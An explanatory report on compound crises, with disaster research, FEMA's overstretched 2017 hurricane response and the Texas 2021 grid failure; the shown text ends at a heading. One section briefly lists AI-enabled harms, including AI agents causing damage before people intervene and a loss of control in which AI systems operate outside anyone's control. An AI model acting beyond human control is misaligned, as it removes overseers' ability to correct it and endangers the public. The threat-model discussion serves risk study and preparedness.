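# Compound crises and how institutions cope when AI-enabled harms arrive together

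## What a compound crisis is and how AI could link separate harms

A compound crisis is two or more harmful events that overlap in time or feed each other, so that the same responders have to handle them together. On 18 May 2020 Cyclone Amphan, a category 5 storm, was moving up the Bay of Bengal towards the Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh, where about a million people lived. Four days earlier the camps had recorded their first cases of Covid-19. The aid workers running the refugee response now had to prepare for a storm during an epidemic, as Scanlan (2020) recounts in *Compound Risks and Sustainable Security*. Cyclone plans move people into crowded shelters, which makes it harder to keep them apart to slow an epidemic. The storm came ashore further west, in India, and the camps escaped the worst of it.

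Research on the dangers of artificial intelligence has mostly studied harms one at a time. It uses threat models, which describe who or what could cause a harm, by what steps, and how likely and severe it would be. Separate threat models cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI systems that escape control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) analyses its risks independently but notes that real risks are far more complex and interconnected. Whether this separation understates the danger depends on how likely AI is to make harms coincide and what happens to responders when they do.

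### Simultaneous, consecutive and cascading events

Disaster researchers have studied overlapping crises for longer, but they use competing terms. In *Understanding Compound, Interconnected, Interacting, and Cascading Risks*, Pescaroli and Alexander (2018) warned that careless use of those four adjectives could cause confusion and duplicate research, and tried to give each a distinct meaning. For responders, the useful questions are when the events happen and whether one causes another.

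Compound risk is Pescaroli and Alexander's term for extreme events that happen at the same time, whether or not one caused the other. The events may interact or merely coincide, like an earthquake during a spell of intense cold, an example from *What are Cascading Disasters?* (Alexander and Pescaroli, 2019). In 2020 East Africa had desert locusts and Covid-19 together. Kenya was facing its worst locust invasion in 70 years, and the pandemic disrupted supplies of the pesticides and equipment needed to fight it. Climate scientists also use "compound" for ordinary conditions that add up to an extreme one. *Why We Can No Longer Ignore Consecutive Disasters* (de Ruiter, Couasnon and colleagues, 2020) cites the Californian drought of 2014, when the shortage of rain set no record but coincided with unusual heat.

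De Ruiter and colleagues define consecutive disasters as those that follow one another and whose direct impacts overlap in space before recovery from the earlier one is complete. The gap between them can therefore be days or years. Haiti was still recovering from several tropical cyclones when an earthquake struck some 18 months later, in 2010. The earthquake left 1.5 million people homeless and contributed to the return of cholera after more than a century, which put further pressure on health and emergency services. Whether disasters count as consecutive also depends on the scale considered. About 20 cyclones hit the Philippines each year, so the national government may go from one recovery straight into the next, while any given village probably suffers damage from only one storm in a season. Risk assessments that consider one hazard at a time often miss these overlaps because they assume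 that a place has returned to its old level of risk by the time the next event arrives.

In a cascading event, one thing sets off the next. The National Academies' *Resilience for Compounding and Cascading Events* defines a cascading hazard as a primary event followed by a chain of consequences, which may be smaller than the original. In 2018, the geographer Susan Cutter used a stricter definition, in which the secondary events tend to be at least as serious as the first. The Japanese disaster of March 2011 fits both definitions. The earthquake itself killed about 100 people, by Alexander and Pescaroli's figures, and the tsunami it caused killed at least 19,360. The water then knocked out the cooling systems of the Fukushima nuclear plant, and the disaster halted production at car factories in Europe. Alexander and Pescaroli attribute such jumps in severity to "escalation points", where several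 weaknesses overlap. Modern infrastructure has many of them, as the Texas power failure of February 2021 showed.

The categories overlap. Scanlan considered the cyclone and the epidemic in Bangladesh both a compound risk and an interconnected one (a risk that arises between people, technology and the environment). A compound crisis can take any of the three forms, as long as the effects, and the response to them, can no longer be separated.

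Researchers at the Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, use "polycrisis" for crises in several global systems that have become causally entangled and so damage humanity's prospects. Their standard example is 2008 and 2009, when financial stress combined with tight oil supplies and long-standing strains in food production, causing bankruptcies, high food prices and political unrest across the world. A compound crisis can be local and end in a fortnight, whereas a polycrisis spans the world economy, the climate and politics, and feedback between them keeps it going. Critics of the word reply that people tend to see connections between largely unrelated troubles, and that a crisis can also prompt solutions to other problems. Their first point applies to writing about AI, where a list of harms that might happen in the same year is no evidence that they are linked.

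### Mutual aid and the neighbour who cannot come

Most countries organise emergency response in layers. Local police, fire crews, ambulances and hospitals deal with everyday incidents. When an incident is more than they can handle, they call on neighbouring towns through mutual aid agreements, under which places or organisations lend each other responders and supplies. If they need more help, they turn to the region or state, and then to national agencies with money, specialists and transport.

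Each layer brings more help, but also more people who don't know one another. *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council by E. L. Quarantelli, the sociologist who founded the Disaster Research Center, describes a massive fire at a Canadian plant. The fire never spread beyond one community, yet it drew 348 organisations, including 31 fire departments, 25 provincial bodies and 27 federal ones.

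Mutual aid saves a great deal of money. Suppose that five towns own four fire engines each, and that a big fire takes twelve. No town could fight that fire alone, but none has to buy twelve engines, because the other four towns can send eight between them and still keep eight at home for ordinary calls. If two big fires break out on the same night, they need 24 engines, the towns have only 20, and nobody is left to answer ordinary calls. The arrangement depends on the towns having their big fires on different nights, an assumption seldom written into the agreements.

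Quarantelli's distinction between a disaster and a catastrophe depends largely on that assumption. One of the six differences he lists is the extent of physical damage. Hurricane Hugo destroyed or badly damaged more than 90 per cent of the homes on St Croix, so families could not move in with relatives nearby. Mexico City lost less than two per cent of its housing in the 1985 earthquake, and displaced people went to stay with friends and family. Another difference is that responders in a catastrophe may be dead, injured or without a building to work from. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, anecdotal reports suggested that only about two-thirds of New Orleans police officers turned up and stayed on duty.

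The most important difference for compound crises is that nearby communities cannot help in a catastrophe. The small cities of southern Mississippi would normally have turned to New Orleans, the area's big city, for help, but none came after Katrina because New Orleans was flooded too. Quarantelli adds that stricken neighbours become rivals, competing for staff and supplies from further away.

He had regional storms in mind, but a neighbouring region can also be unable to help because it is busy, even if it is unhurt. Two moderate events, each well within what a region can handle, may together produce something close to a catastrophe in his sense if they use up help from the same neighbours. Distance offers less protection when the harm is digital. Definitions in the disaster literature tie overlap to a place, but two cyberattacks at opposite ends of a country can require the same few specialists.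 Responders are seldom ready for such combinations even when the hazards are familiar. De Ruiter and colleagues note that emergency crews often lack the equipment and training for concurrent disasters, such as when a natural hazard sets off an industrial accident.

### Four ways AI could make harms coincide

An AI-enabled harm is one that people cause with the help of AI, or that AI systems cause themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment that more than 100 experts guided, covers the main candidates:

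- Criminals use AI-generated text, voices and images for scams, fraud, blackmail and fake intimate pictures.
- Propagandists can use AI to manipulate opinion, since in experiments its text changes people's beliefs about as well as human writing does.
- Hackers, including state-linked groups, use AI to help them find software flaws and write malicious code.
- People who want biological or chemical weapons can get information from AI models, including laboratory instructions at expert level, though it remains hard to judge how far the need for materials and equipment still holds them back.
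- AI agents, which act on their own over many steps, can fail and do damage before a person has a chance to step in.
- In a loss of control, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

The assessment also covers lost jobs and weakened human judgement, but those develop slowly and do not call out the emergency services.

Four mechanisms could bring the urgent harms together. They are hypotheses, and real cases can count for or against each of them.

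The simplest link is a capability that helps many kinds of attacker at once. If a new general-purpose model were better than the last one at programming, laboratory protocols and persuasive writing, a ransomware gang, a would-be poisoner and a propagandist would all benefit at the same time. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that polled 272 experts, groups cyber operations, bioengineering and strategic manipulation as dangerous capabilities, and treats containment as infeasible once they have spread. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are the clearest case. According to the International AI Safety Report, developers cannot recall them after release, and users can remove their safeguards more easily. Releasing a more capable model this way would cause a lasting increase in several threats at once.

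A new AI model could help several kinds of attacker, but that would not make their attacks happen in the same week. Fraudsters can use a new model within hours, while a biological weapon still takes materials, equipment and time. The model may also help some attackers more than others. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a better score on an information task does not establish that anyone could carry out the work in a laboratory. This hypothesis predicts a rise in several kinds of attack after one release, and that rise alone would make chance overlaps more common.

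Shared dependence can link harms even without an attacker. If hospitals, banks and power companies all rely on the same model or supplier, a single fault can reach them together. Researchers call the extreme case algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with fields sown with a single crop. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal version to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off, because everyone who uses it makes the same mistakes. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) applies the argument to safety. A small defect in a foundation model, a large model that many products run on, can appear in all of them, and an attack that works on one may work on others with a similar design.

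Buying AI models from different suppliers protects against shared errors less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice tests, looking only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one test, the two wrong answers matched 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected from random guessing. More accurate models agreed more, even when different companies had built them. The same team simulated twenty firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 per cent if the firms had chosen at random. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions,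 although the pattern suggests that their training data included some of the outcomes.

Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that how much of this agreement is excessive depends on what one takes independence to look like, and on which models and questions one includes. This matters for the figures above because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and some applicants fit a job badly, so competent human judges would also agree much more often than chance. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the comparison with crops proves little by itself, and doubts that monoculture raises the risk of the same people being shut out everywhere. These are good objections to the claim that models' judgements are too similar, but they don't address the simpler danger that two hospitals with the same supplier will both lose service when it goes down. Matching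 exam answers are weak evidence about such outages. Better evidence would be unrelated organisations that fail within the same hour and turn out to share a component.

Quarantelli noted that riots and terrorist attacks differ from the disasters he mostly studied because the people behind them intend the damage. An attacker can choose to strike when hospitals are already busy, whereas a hurricane's timing does not depend on that. A single group might plan several attacks for one day to split the defenders. A criminal with no part in the original emergency might also notice it and strike while the victims are short of staff. AI could help the planner by doing some of the work of running several operations at once. It could help the opportunist by turning the morning's news into convincing fraudulent messages, in any language, before the authorities have put out their own. However, someone who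 wants a ransom needs a victim who can still pay, and a plan with many parts gives investigators more chances to discover it. Opportunism requires much less of the attacker than coordination does, so past crises are more likely to include it.

Finally, one harm may cause the next. Sienicki and Sienicki sketch a chain in which damage to infrastructure impairs communication, poor communication weakens coordination, and false information then hinders repair. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise says that disruption from AI might come as a cascade of harms rather than as distinct events. Harms are often linked because one reduces what *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) calls coping capacity, the resources and systems that let a society absorb a shock, respond to it and recover in its immediate aftermath. For example, a cyberattack on a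 hospital lowers the capacity to cope with an outbreak, even if the two have unrelated causes.

The response to one emergency can also cause another. Containing an AI system that has escaped control might mean restricting or shutting down critical infrastructure, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) treats the harm from such a shutdown as something societies have to prepare for separately.

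Sienicki and Sienicki say they have not established that a cascade is the most likely route to a very bad outcome. A single direct attack could do as much harm, and some interactions give institutions a chance to contain the damage. Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish a cascade from a common weakness that makes several services fail under the same conditions, because the two look alike from outside. An investigator who finds two failures in one week still has to show whether either caused the other.

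## Three hurricanes in four weeks: the US federal response in 2017

In 2017 three major hurricanes struck the United States within four weeks, and wildfires in California overlapped with the recovery. None of these disasters caused another, but all of them required help from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates national help when a disaster is more than a state can manage. The season is therefore a good test of how unrelated emergencies affect the responders they share. FEMA (2018) examined its own performance in an after-action report, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, covered the season in *2017 Hurricanes and Wildfires* (2018).

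Hurricane Harvey reached Texas on 25 August as a category 4 storm and stayed near Houston for several days, dropping more than 60 inches (1.5 metres) of rain east of the city. The floods drove 780,000 people from their homes. Irma passed just north of the US Virgin Islands and Puerto Rico on 6 September and reached Florida four days later, after local authorities had told a record 6.8 million people to evacuate. Maria crossed Puerto Rico on 20 September and left all 3.7 million residents without electricity. Another hurricane, Jose, never made landfall but delayed ships carrying food and water to the islands. By the end of November, wildfires in California had killed 44 people and damaged or destroyed nearly 10,000 buildings.

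### What FEMA had left when Maria struck

FEMA had planned for some overlap. Its staffing target of 16,305 disaster workers would have let it handle two of the largest disasters, which it calls Level 1, alongside seven smaller ones. It estimates that one Level 1 disaster takes 6,630 people. In August 2017 it had 10,683 workers, too few for two such disasters even if all had been available, and nearly 30 per cent of its workforce was already deployed to smaller disasters. FEMA then faced five Level 1 disasters that year, compared with ten from 1997 to 2014.

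FEMA's plans for particular places were narrower, and the agency acknowledges that it wrote them for one disaster at a time. They could be very accurate for a single storm. The Florida plan projected that 31.3 per cent of residents would lose power, and 31.8 per cent did. The Caribbean plans assumed that a staging area in either Puerto Rico or the Virgin Islands would survive a major hurricane, so that supplies for one territory could come through the other, but Irma and Maria between them hit both territories.

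On the day Maria came ashore, all 16 of FEMA's incident management teams, which go in early to lead a federal response, were in the field. By GAO's count, three of them were already in the islands. Three days later, two of FEMA's 36 mobile communications teams were free. FEMA sorts its disaster workers into 23 "cadres" by the kind of work they do. Currie (2022), who directs GAO's work on disasters, testified to Congress that 18 of these cadres had a quarter or less of their staff available when Maria struck.

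The shortage also left many roles to uncertified staff. GAO found that in October, at the height of the deployments, 54 per cent of staff were serving in roles for which they did not hold the title "Qualified" under FEMA's own system. The effect on the quality of the work is less clear. Interviewees told FEMA that many uncertified staff did their jobs perfectly well, while Currie reported that participants in GAO's focus groups said colleagues with the title did not always have the skills. The figure is therefore better evidence of a shortage of certified people than of bad work, though FEMA concedes that field promotions put some staff into jobs beyond their capabilities.

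FEMA could move staff from one disaster to another, but it could not reuse supplies. It kept a warehouse in Puerto Rico to respond quickly there and in the US Virgin Islands. After Irma it sent out more than 80 per cent of the warehouse's stock of selected items, and Maria arrived before it could restock. A barge from the mainland takes six or seven days, plus time for loading and unloading, and Maria had closed every port and airport in Puerto Rico. On 23 September, after the port of San Juan reopened, a barge unloaded 6,000 camp beds, 31 generators and 924,000 litres of water, or about a quarter of a litre per resident. Many later containers were labelled only "disaster supplies", so staff had to open them to identify the contents. FEMA had a system for tracking shipments, but 81 per cent of the people trained to use it were already committed to Texas or Florida.

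FEMA began the season with 59 contracts negotiated in advance, but Harvey and Irma exhausted those for meals, tarpaulins and water. For Maria it had to find new suppliers for millions of items, often for delivery within days or hours. In about three months it committed more than $3 billion through 1,464 contract actions for the three hurricanes, compared with a recent average of about $1.3 billion a year for all its contracts. FEMA calls this a success and points out that it cancelled only three contracts, but that count doesn't measure how late the goods arrived. Other shortages were outside its control. GAO found that damage in so many places at once left too few debris-removal contractors, which delayed a first step in recovery.

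FEMA found a great deal of surge capacity, meaning extra responders it could bring in quickly. It closed nine field offices early to free their staff, borrowed 4,063 people from other federal agencies (compared with 1,194 after Hurricane Sandy in 2012) and raised the number of people answering survivors' calls from 590 to 7,377. Most of the borrowed staff did work that needed little training. Experienced managers were much harder to find, and FEMA hired 30 emergency managers from four states partly to fill this gap.

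### Aid and deaths

GAO counted what the federal government had in place just before each landfall.

| | Harvey, Texas | Irma, Florida | Irma, Puerto Rico and Virgin Islands | Maria, Puerto Rico and Virgin Islands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal staff | 784 | 16,639 | 2,257 | 2,763 |
| Meals | 306,966 | 4.8 million | 1 million | 1.6 million |
| Litres of water | 96,978 | 9.9 million | 2 million | 698,570 |
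| Generators | 35 | 0 | 24 | 4 |

The islands had more staff and meals in place before Maria than Texas had before Harvey. They also had roughly as many federal staff per resident as Florida, which has between five and six times Puerto Rico's population. But Texas and Florida needed less in place before the storms, because FEMA's two largest warehouses, in Fort Worth and Atlanta, were close by and most main roads reopened within a few days. Before Maria, the islands had a third of the water and a sixth of the generators that had been there before Irma, and Maria did far more damage.

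The gap widened after landfall. Willison (2021), whose 2019 study with colleagues compared the three responses, told the US Commission on Civil Rights that federal money and staff had reached Texas and Florida much faster and on a larger scale than Puerto Rico. The differences did not match the severity of the storms or the need they left behind. FEMA's figures fit the point about speed, since its staffing in Puerto Rico did not peak until 26 January 2018, four months after the storm. But by the end of April 2018 FEMA had committed $12.8 billion to Maria, more than half of its total for the three hurricanes and the fires, and GAO describes the Puerto Rico effort as the largest and longest single response in the agency's history. The Maria spending covers seven months on an island that had lost its whole power supply, so it could far exceed the other totals even if the first weeks went badly.

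Estimates of the deaths vary far more than estimates of the money. FEMA's report gives 103 deaths in the United States from Harvey and 96 from Irma. Puerto Rico's first official count for Maria was 64. According to *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, that was a gross underestimate because the island had not adopted the federal procedure for certifying deaths that a disaster causes directly or indirectly. A study for the Puerto Rican government put the toll at 2,975, which the governor accepted. A later review of the estimates accounted for people who had left the island and put the toll at 3,000 to 3,500 between September 2017 and early spring 2018. *Hurricane María and Public Health in Puerto Rico* also cites the highest of these figures, 4,645, which Harvard researchers extrapolated from a survey sample. Excess-death estimates compare the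 deaths that occurred with the number expected without a storm, so they include people who died weeks later because they lacked power or medical care. If the toll was near 3,000, most of the victims died in ways that doctors did not tie to the hurricane at the time, and many probably died during the months when the speed of the response still mattered.

### Why help came late to Puerto Rico

GAO attributes the slow response to the territories' distance from the mainland, their limited readiness for a category 5 hurricane, and the order of the storms, which left FEMA short of staff. Critics also blame politics.

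Distance would have slowed the response even if Maria had been the only storm of the year. FEMA knew this from a 2014 exercise in Alaska, which showed that deliveries outside the mainland took longer than expected. Its warehouse in Puerto Rico was meant to solve the problem, but the response to Irma had largely emptied it, so the week's sailing time mattered much more.

The island was also in poor condition before the storm. Its government owed $74 billion and had put off maintaining the electricity grid, and its economy had shrunk by nearly 15 per cent in ten years. Most of the main island's grid stayed down until 17 November. With 95 per cent of mobile phone towers out of service, officials struggled to find out what people needed and where. FEMA's plans left the distribution of food and water to the territory, although an exercise in 2011 had shown that Puerto Rico would need extensive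 federal help to move supplies. FEMA ended up distributing the food and water itself. The grid failure also affected patients on the mainland, and FEMA had to ship critical medicines off the island to meet national demand.

The weak grid also has political causes. *Race and Racism as Structural Determinants for Emergency and Recovery Response* connects the island's decay to debt, austerity and its status as a territory whose residents cannot vote for president and lack full representation in Congress. The narrower political claim is that the federal government favoured Texas and Florida after the storms hit. *Political Determinants of Disaster Responses* looks for the reasons in six months of congressional speeches on hurricane aid. Speeches are better evidence of how legislators argued over money than of why people and supplies were slow to reach San Juan in September. The mismatch between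 aid and need that Willison describes doesn't establish favouritism either, because an exhausted agency would have given too little help to whichever place was hit last.

The California wildfires are a partial check on whether exhausted capacity alone could delay federal help. California is on the mainland, has far more money than Puerto Rico and sends the largest delegation of any state to Congress. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Report Says Lack of Staff, Resources, Planning Hurt FEMA’s 2017 Disaster* (2018) reported from GAO's findings that FEMA was at first slow to send staff to the fires because most of its workforce was already working on the hurricanes. Exhausted capacity was thus enough to delay help even to a place with none of the island's disadvantages. The delay seems to have done much less harm in California, since GAO judged that earlier planning and exercises had eased the response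 there, as in Texas and Florida. If I am right that exhaustion made the help late, distance and the failed grid would still account for much of the harm the delay did.

 The effect of politics is the hardest to isolate, because Maria came last and also struck the place with the least influence in Washington.

### What FEMA learned, and what it lost

*The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management* (Kreibich et al., 2022) compared 45 pairs of floods or droughts that struck the same region years apart. Damage was generally lower the second time, except where the hazard was more severe than anything the region had experienced. Those regions had years to improve their defences, whereas Irma and Maria were two weeks apart, too close together for FEMA to refill a warehouse. The study is a reason to expect learning between seasons, but not within a single compound crisis.

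GAO reported that FEMA updated its hurricane plans for every state and territory and held a two-week exercise before the 2018 season. FEMA next faced a comparable test in 2024, when Hurricane Helene reached Florida on 26 September and caused catastrophic flooding far inland, and Hurricane Milton hit Florida on 9 October. Two days before Milton, 9 per cent of FEMA's disaster staff, or 1,217 people, were free to deploy, according to WLRN's *As major hurricane approaches Florida, FEMA faces severe staffing shortage* (2024). The share was 19 per cent at the same point in October 2017. One of the 50 officials who can direct a federal disaster operation was available.

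FEMA's administrator, Deanne Criswell, said that the agency had all the staff it needed for both storms, according to Government Executive's *FEMA vows readiness as it prepares responses to concurrent crises* (2024). By 1 November 2024 the share of staff available had fallen to 4 per cent, including nine of the 2,585 people who help survivors apply for aid and 13 of the 1,637 who handle supplies. These figures measure what FEMA had left for another disaster when it had already sent a record 13,500 employees into the field, so they don't prove her wrong. The experience of survivors is better evidence of strain. E&E News' *FEMA didn’t answer almost half the calls it received for disaster aid* described a week in October when just over half of calls were answered. GAO's *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series*, published in September 2025, adds that undertrained staff had to pass difficult applications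 to experienced colleagues, and that about 500,000 applications were waiting in December.

FEMA's disaster staff had grown since 2017, but its workload had grown faster. If 1,217 people were 9 per cent of the staff, the total was about 13,500, up from 10,683 in August 2017. FEMA had 692 declared disasters still open when Harvey struck and 1,048 in June 2025, counting fires in both years. Recovery work can occupy staff for years, which leaves fewer people available when a new season starts. The share of disaster staff available on 1 June, when the hurricane season begins, was 31 per cent in 2021, 34 in 2022, 24 in 2023, 17 in 2024 and 12 in 2025.

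FEMA was also about 35 per cent short of its own staffing targets at the start of the 2022 fiscal year. GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026) found some improvement after that, with the number of cadres that had filled less than 70 per cent of their posts falling from 13 of 23 in October 2023 to nine in November 2024. The federal government then began to shrink the agency. More than 4,300 employees, about 17 per cent of the workforce, left in the 2025 fiscal year, and a hiring freeze lasted from January 2025 until May 2026. Between January 2025 and January 2026, 58 senior executives left, compared with about 13 in a normal year. In December 2025, FEMA submitted a staffing plan that proposed cutting the workforce to 11,383, although its own offices had recommended keeping about 23,000.

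At the same time, FEMA could borrow fewer staff from other agencies because those agencies were making their own cuts. About 1,290 volunteers from these agencies deployed for Hurricanes Helene and Milton. FEMA expected to have 600 available in 2025 and about 240 in 2026. GAO found no evidence that anyone had analysed FEMA's needs before the cuts, and warned of critically low staffing if large disasters coincided in the 2026 season. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees FEMA, agreed to produce a strategic plan and a workforce analysis, but only after the Senate had confirmed a new administrator.

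When floods killed more than 130 people in Texas in July 2025, 15 per cent of FEMA's disaster staff were available, and survivors faced long waits and unanswered calls because the agency had cut its call-centre staff. In July 2026 the same part of Texas flooded again before it had recovered, while smoke from Canadian wildfires reached the Midwest and Northeast during a spell of extreme heat on the East Coast. Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication, reported that the advice for heat conflicted with the advice for smoke, because officials often send families to outdoor splash pads in a heatwave, which makes less sense when the air is dangerous to breathe. Josh Morton, president of the International Association of Emergency Managers, said that national responders were not overstretched at that point, but had been during Helene and Milton, for example.

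## The Texas power failure of February 2021

The disasters that left FEMA short of staff in 2017 were separate, but in Texas in February 2021 a single cold spell damaged several systems at once, and some of those failures made others worse. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that carries about 90 per cent of the state's electricity. In the early hours of 15 February it began ordering local utilities to cut off customers to keep the whole grid from failing. The cuts lasted nearly three days and removed 20,000 megawatts (MW) of demand at their peak. They made up most of the largest deliberate power cut in US history.

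The fullest account is *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), a joint inquiry by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid. It covers Texas and two neighbouring grid areas that had similar but milder problems, so several of its totals are for all three areas combined.

### How cold became a shortage

Forecasters saw the Arctic air coming in early February, and on 8 February ERCOT told power plants to prepare. Wind turbines iced up first. By 13 February ERCOT reported 13,000 MW of wind capacity out, while gas plants had lost only 5,000 MW, according to *Winterization of Texan power system infrastructure is profitable but risky* (2021). The grid coped, partly because planners do not count on much wind in a Texan winter.

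The next week was far colder, with lows of about −14°C in Austin and −12°C in Houston. Many southern homes have back-up electric heaters that switch on only in a hard freeze, so demand climbs steeply as the temperature drops. Demand reached 69,871 MW, a winter record, at 8 p.m. on Sunday 14 February. Generators began to fail quickly at about 10 p.m., and ERCOT lost roughly another 6,000 MW of generation in three hours, more than half of it to freezing.

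Many of these failures started with a small part, such as a sensing line, a thin water-filled tube that power plants use to measure pressure or water levels. If the water freezes, the plant's control system gets a false reading and may shut the plant down. One coal unit stopped while producing 577 MW because a frozen line wrongly indicated too much water in its boiler. FERC and NERC estimate that protecting instruments, sensing lines and turbine blades could have cut such losses in ERCOT by two-thirds.

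Across the three grid areas, 1,045 generating units had a combined 4,124 outages, reductions in output and failures to start between 8 and 20 February. Freezing caused 44.2 per cent of these, and fuel problems, mostly shortages of natural gas, caused 31.4 per cent. Mechanical and electrical faults caused another 21 per cent and became more common as the temperature fell. So almost every kind of failure had some link to the cold. Yet 81 per cent of the freezing failures happened at temperatures the plants were supposed to withstand. In ERCOT alone, an average of 34,000 MW of generation was unavailable for more than two days, equal to nearly half of record demand.

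The two neighbouring areas could buy power from further east, where the weather was milder, and at one point on 15 February they were importing nearly 13,000 MW. ERCOT's grid is almost separate from the rest of the country, so it can import little more than 1,000 MW. Even these imports fell at midday on 15 February, when the grid operator to the north, which was ordering power cuts itself, reduced its exports to Texas by about 250 MW for up to two hours.

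### Grid frequency and the hours after midnight

Electricity on the American grid alternates 60 times a second (60 hertz), and the large generators in ERCOT's network turn in step with it. When customers draw more power than the plants supply, the generators slow down as some of their momentum goes to cover the difference, and the frequency drops. The frequency normally stays between 59.95 and 60.05 hertz.

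Running too slowly can damage a turbine, so power plants have relays that automatically disconnect them if the grid's frequency stays low. In ERCOT, relays would have disconnected about 17,000 MW of generation after nine minutes below 59.4 hertz. Losing those plants would have lowered the frequency further and could have blacked out the entire grid.

ERCOT declared an emergency at 12:15 a.m. on 15 February and called on large customers to reduce their use, as they had agreed in advance to do. At 1:20 it ordered the first cut to other customers, 1,000 MW, and the frequency was back to normal six minutes later. But between 1:44 and 1:49 another five plants failed, removing 1,712 MW of supply, and a second cut of 1,000 MW was too small to make up for the loss. ERCOT ordered another 3,000 MW cut at 1:50. A minute later the frequency fell below 59.4 hertz, which started the nine-minute countdown.

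Cuts take time to work because ERCOT orders them and local utilities carry them out. At 1:54 the frequency reached its lowest point, 59.304 hertz. At 59.3, separate relays would have started disconnecting customers automatically, and a few of them did trip. ERCOT ordered another 3,500 MW off at 1:55, and the frequency rose above 59.4 again after four minutes and 23 seconds below it. ERCOT had ordered cuts totaling 10,500 MW by 2 a.m. and 20,000 MW by 7 p.m.

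Utilities normally rotate such cuts so that each neighbourhood loses power only briefly. This time they had too little demand left to rotate, because at least a quarter had to stay on the automatic relays in case the frequency plunged again, and utilities also exempted hospitals, police stations and other critical customers. Some people were without power for as long as four days.

### The loop between gas and electricity

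Gas-fired plants need a steady supply by pipeline, and the cold cut production. Wells froze, companies shut others down to protect them, and icy roads kept crews from reaching the sites. At its lowest, Texas gas production was 70 per cent below the January average. At the same time, households wanted more gas for heating. Only 29 per cent of the gas-fired units that lost output for lack of fuel had firm contracts for both the gas and its transport.

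Gas wells and processing plants run partly on electricity. Utilities keep lists of critical customers to spare in a power cut, but most of the gas facilities in the inquiry's survey were not on them. ERCOT decided how much demand to cut and left the choice of circuits to the utilities. Some of the cuts hit gas facilities, which ERCOT had not foreseen. Less gas then reached the power plants, so ERCOT had less electricity to distribute.

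The loop was real but probably not the main cause of the shortage. Of the gas-fired units that had fuel trouble, 60 per cent had already had it by 14 February, before ERCOT cut off any customers. FERC and NERC attribute 58 per cent of the fall in gas production to freezing and other direct effects of the weather, and a little over a fifth to lost power, including at sites where ice brought down the lines. Lost power accounted for 18.1 per cent of the production shortfall on the gas industry's day that ended at 9 a.m. on 15 February, less than eight hours into the cuts, and 21.6 per cent two days later, at the worst point for gas. Nobody recorded which sites lost power to the weather and which to the cuts, so the inquiry could not measure the loop's effect exactly.

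### Heat, water and deaths

Homes without electricity soon lost their heating, and many also lost safe water because pipes burst and power cuts lowered the pressure in the mains. Authorities told more than 14 million people in cities including Houston, San Antonio and Austin to boil their water. Denton lost its gas supply and had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations.

According to the inquiry, more than 4.5 million people lost power. *A multi-stage probabilistic framework to estimate gas-fired generator performance* (2026) reports that more than four million customers did. A customer is usually a household or business, so the number of people was probably much higher. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the state's losses at $80 billion to $130 billion.

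At least 210 people died, most of them because of the power cuts. Some froze, some died of illnesses that the cold made worse, and others, including a mother and her seven-year-old daughter, died of carbon monoxide poisoning. As with Puerto Rico's first count after Hurricane Maria, the true toll may be much higher.

### ERCOT's worst case

ERCOT (2020) published its assessment of the coming winter on 5 November 2020. It expected to have enough power, but it also tested more severe conditions. The table compares three of its cases with what happened.

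| MW | Expected peak | Low wind | Extreme demand and outages | February 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 57,699 | 57,699 | 67,208 | 76,819 (estimate without cuts) |
| Plant out of service | 8,616 | 8,616 | 13,953 | about 34,000 (two-day average, including wind) |
| Wind output | 7,070 | 1,791 | 7,070 | 3,100 (three-day average) |
| Left over | 16,198 | 10,919 | 1,352 | cuts of up to 20,000 |

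In ERCOT's most extreme scenario, the grid would have had 1,352 MW to spare, less than the 2,300 MW of reserves below which ERCOT declares an emergency. That scenario assumed ordinary wind, but high demand, plant failures and low wind can easily coincide on a cold, still morning. FERC and NERC combined all three risks and calculated a shortage of 3,927 MW. The same calculation would have shown planners beforehand that the grid could run out of power.

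The real shortage was still several times larger. Demand was 9,600 MW above the worst case, and the missing capacity was more than twice as large. Wind does not explain the difference, since it averaged more than in ERCOT's low-wind case, though it dropped to about 500 MW at one point. So ERCOT had left low wind out of its worst case and had also set demand and outages too low.

According to the assessment's notes, ERCOT took its extreme demand from the cold winter of 2011, but its extreme outages from the three winters before 2020, with an allowance for fuel shortages in January 2018. In the 2011 freeze, ERCOT had lost 14,702 MW to unplanned failures alone. Its worst case for 2021 therefore assumed less lost capacity, even with planned maintenance included, than its grid had lost to unplanned failures ten years earlier.

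A report by regulators after the 2011 freeze had recommended better winter protection. More than 40 per cent of plant owners and operators in ERCOT and the area to its east told the 2021 inquiry that they had not adopted specific recommendations from that report or from NERC's later guidance. ERCOT and the regional reliability body visited 75 to 80 generating units in a typical year, but in the winter of 2020–21 they did the checks remotely because of Covid-19. Nobody knows whether in-person visits would have caught more problems. About 82 per cent of the companies that had declared themselves ready for winter had at least one unit fail or lose output because of freezing.

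### Why generators fail together

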